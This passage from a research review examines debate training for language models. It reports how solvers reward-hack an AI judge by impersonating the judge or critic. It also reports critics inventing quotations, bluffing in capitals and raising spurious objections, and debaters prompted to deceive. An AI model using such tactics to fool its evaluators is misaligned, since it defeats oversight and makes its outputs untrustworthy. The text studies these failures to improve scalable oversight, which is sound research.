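This percentage is imprecise because both differences are small. If debate's true peak were 73.7 per cent, the lower end of its 95 per cent interval, the share recovered would be about 23 per cent. If instead the peak for verified answers were at the lower end of its interval, the share would be about 66 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

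They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. Developers who have no correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training. A method that stays near its peak is much safer for them.

Some of debate's apparent stability may come from slower training. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A baseline trained equally slowly might also have taken longer to exploit the judge. Researchers could separate the effect of debate from that of slower training by comparing the judge's reliability at points where the debate and baseline solvers had changed by the same amount.

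### What the judge accepted

Without a critic, the solver learned to write remarks as if it were the judge or the absent critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such remarks by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9, in order, to a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top letter. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the solver must find how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would be typed first after lunch, so it counted only the possible sets of letters left over from 1 to 7 and answered 2^7, or 128.

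But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss might deliver it at any time in the afternoon. If k of the earlier letters are left, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places among them or be missing from the list, which gives k + 2 possible orders. The right answer is the sum of (7 choose k) × (k + 2) for k from 0 to 7, which is 704.

The solver also wrote comments as if from the critic, such as "Bob can't find flaws", though the critic took no part. The judge repeated the solver's steps and accepted 128. Each step followed from the false assumption, so the judge could check them one by one without noticing what the solver had left out.

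In debates, a critic helped the judge find mistakes. In one, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It worked out a condition that any solution must meet, then wrongly assumed that meeting the condition was enough. The critic pointed out that, at the solver's value, a certain equation had only one real root, but the problem required three. As Irving and colleagues had hoped, this narrowed the dispute to a claim the judge could check without solving the whole problem. The judge ruled against the solver.

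The researchers also trained models on a fifth of the problems. These models learned to exploit the judge faster, and this skill carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across questions, whereas each problem may need different mathematics. If so, training on a few questions where the judge is easily fooled could make the model behave worse on many others.

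The researchers tried two other ways to help the judge. When they showed it two solutions and asked for the better one, reward hacking developed faster than in the baseline. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the solver later exploited the judge more severely. Shorter steps don't help if the judge still accepts a false one, and the researchers suspect that the format also left the solver less capacity for the mathematics.

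### The critic exploits the judge too

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. Later it rarely did, even though one version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections identified real gaps, but others were quibbles, such as whether a problem's numbers should be real or complex. The critic's reward encouraged objections because it was higher whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was right.

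The critic lost reward if its visible objection exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Its private reasoning had no limit. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour long answers. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

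The critic also had the advantage of speaking second, so it could adapt its objection to the solution, whereas the solver had to write something that would withstand any objection. Word limits reduce this advantage, but they may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. The three limits gave similar peak accuracy, so there is no sign that the shortest one reduced accuracy on these problems. Explaining a flaw in a long research report might take more than 150 words.

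In their post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers say they mostly don't care what the critic does, as long as it leads to correct and well-behaved solutions. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. On this view, debate can work as intended even if the critic lies.

That is a reasonable standard for producing a better solver, but it leaves the solver's legibility uncertain. The judge's reliability was measured on verdicts it reached after reading a critique. A user who sees only the solution may be worse at catching its mistakes.

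A further experiment suggests that the critic could recognise more errors than it could explain. The researchers kept the solver fixed and used correct answers to train the critic. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for saying whether a solution was right, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or may have changed its verdict too rarely, but they haven't tested either explanation.

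### Weaker judges and extra rounds

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to under 50 words. The judge could no longer solve most of the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debate. They also tried a longer debate, in which the solver could answer the critic before the judge decided.

With the weakened judge, the judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy were highest with a critique and a rebuttal, lower with only a critique and lowest with neither. Adding the rebuttal brought the solver's accuracy nearly back to its level with the ordinary judge and one critique. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, the rebuttal had no benefit, perhaps because one critique already kept that judge reliable.

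Weakening the judge made bluffing effective. When the debate ended with the critique, the critic regularly invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. It put its claims in bold or capital letters and easily swayed the judge. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. When the solver could reply, it also used capitals and made accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics.

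This result supports extra rounds, but not because the debaters became more honest. The solver's reply may have helped the judge recognise a bluff, or it may only have offset the critic's advantage of speaking last. Having both debaters write their final statements at the same time could help separate these explanations. By contrast, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed improvement, though they studied models set up to underperform deliberately on certain topics.

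The DeepMind researchers also prompted debaters to deceive the judge. When they told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower. Training raised it to about the same peak as without the prompt, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a false answer. With the weakened judge, a critic prompted to mislead invented errors throughout training. The judge became less reliable, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. The researchers call this a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a deceptive habit a model has learned.

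### Why the training experiments disagree

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with those of another debate-training experiment from 2026. That experiment also trained a model on maths with a weaker judge, and the solver became more accurate. But the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse.

The solver can improve even while the critic misleads the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, points out that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 80 per cent of right solutions and 90 per cent of wrong ones. The judge's verdicts would be useless for deciding whether to trust a solution. But right solutions would still earn twice as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training would favour them.

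The DeepMind researchers think the other experiment's problems were too easy, because the model could already solve most of them and the judge could assess most solutions. They believe the experimenters therefore limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of text) to leave room for improvement.

Easy problems could encourage critics to be dishonest. If the solver gets 95 out of 100 problems right, a critic can win only five debates by finding real mistakes, and must attack correct solutions to win any more. If the solver gets only 65 right, the critic can win 35 debates honestly. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so this explanation is plausible but untested. A proper test would train the same debaters on easy and hard problems, with the same judge and word limit.

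The evidence is better for the effects of the judge's strength and of limits on the critic, because the DeepMind researchers varied each within their own set-up. A weaker judge was less reliable, and the critic dominated when the word limit was removed. However, the runs without limits were only preliminary, and nobody has shown that a word limit would have prevented the spurious objections in the other experiment.

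### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment used selection as a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the combinations. To increase the pressure on each role separately, the researchers calculated how often the chosen solution would be right if the solver, the critic or both could pick the best of several attempts. The 28 questions in the main test covered programming, ARC puzzles and formal proofs.

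On the programming problems, choosing solutions only for the judge's approval made the solver win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique counteracted this. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. On the first two tasks, debate also did better than letting the solver think for a similar amount of extra text. Using the critic's most effective objections instead of ordinary ones barely changed accuracy.

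This last result seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which training the solver against a fixed critic worked no better than having no critic. DeepMind concluded that the critic had to learn alongside the solver. One possible explanation, also untested, is that a solver in long training can discover what a fixed critic always misses and use it on every question, whereas selection can't develop such a habit because it chooses among solutions to one question at a time. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its samples were too small to detect minor benefits from a better critic, and that stronger pressure on the solver might reveal them.

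One of its examples shows that an objection can persuade the judge and still be wrong. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. In the simplest disputed case, the walk starts at a central point with two neighbours, and the formula gives 6. One critique also calculated 6, so it missed the error, and the judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being right. Another critique wrongly said the answer should be 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

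The right answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour, one to return and an average of three more to reach the other neighbour. The program was therefore wrong, but the critic convinced the judge of this with a calculation that was also wrong. The judge had to answer in a single word, so it had no room to check the calculation. Selection rewarded the critic for persuading the judge despite the error.

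### Training prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in prover-estimator debate on questions about QuALITY stories. In this form of debate, an estimator gives probabilities for the prover's subclaims instead of locating the flaw. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the final claims.

Training consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled on strategies that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may not find the honest strategy even when the game rewards honesty in theory, a possibility that Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof had left open.

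The experiment is weak evidence against the protocol. The prover and estimator began as copies of a model with only one billion parameters. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, and the scoring recorded these failures as perfect results. The rewards also differed from those in the original protocol, where the estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator to minimise the squared error of its probabilities, so it received a penalty of 0.81 for giving 0.9 to a false subclaim.

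Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size isn't the only cause of the failures, because the failures correspond to theoretical assumptions that training violated. They may be right, but small models could violate the same assumptions because they can't split a claim sensibly or estimate a probability. Repeating the experiment with models that can do both before training begins would show whether the failures come from the models' limited ability or from the way they learn.
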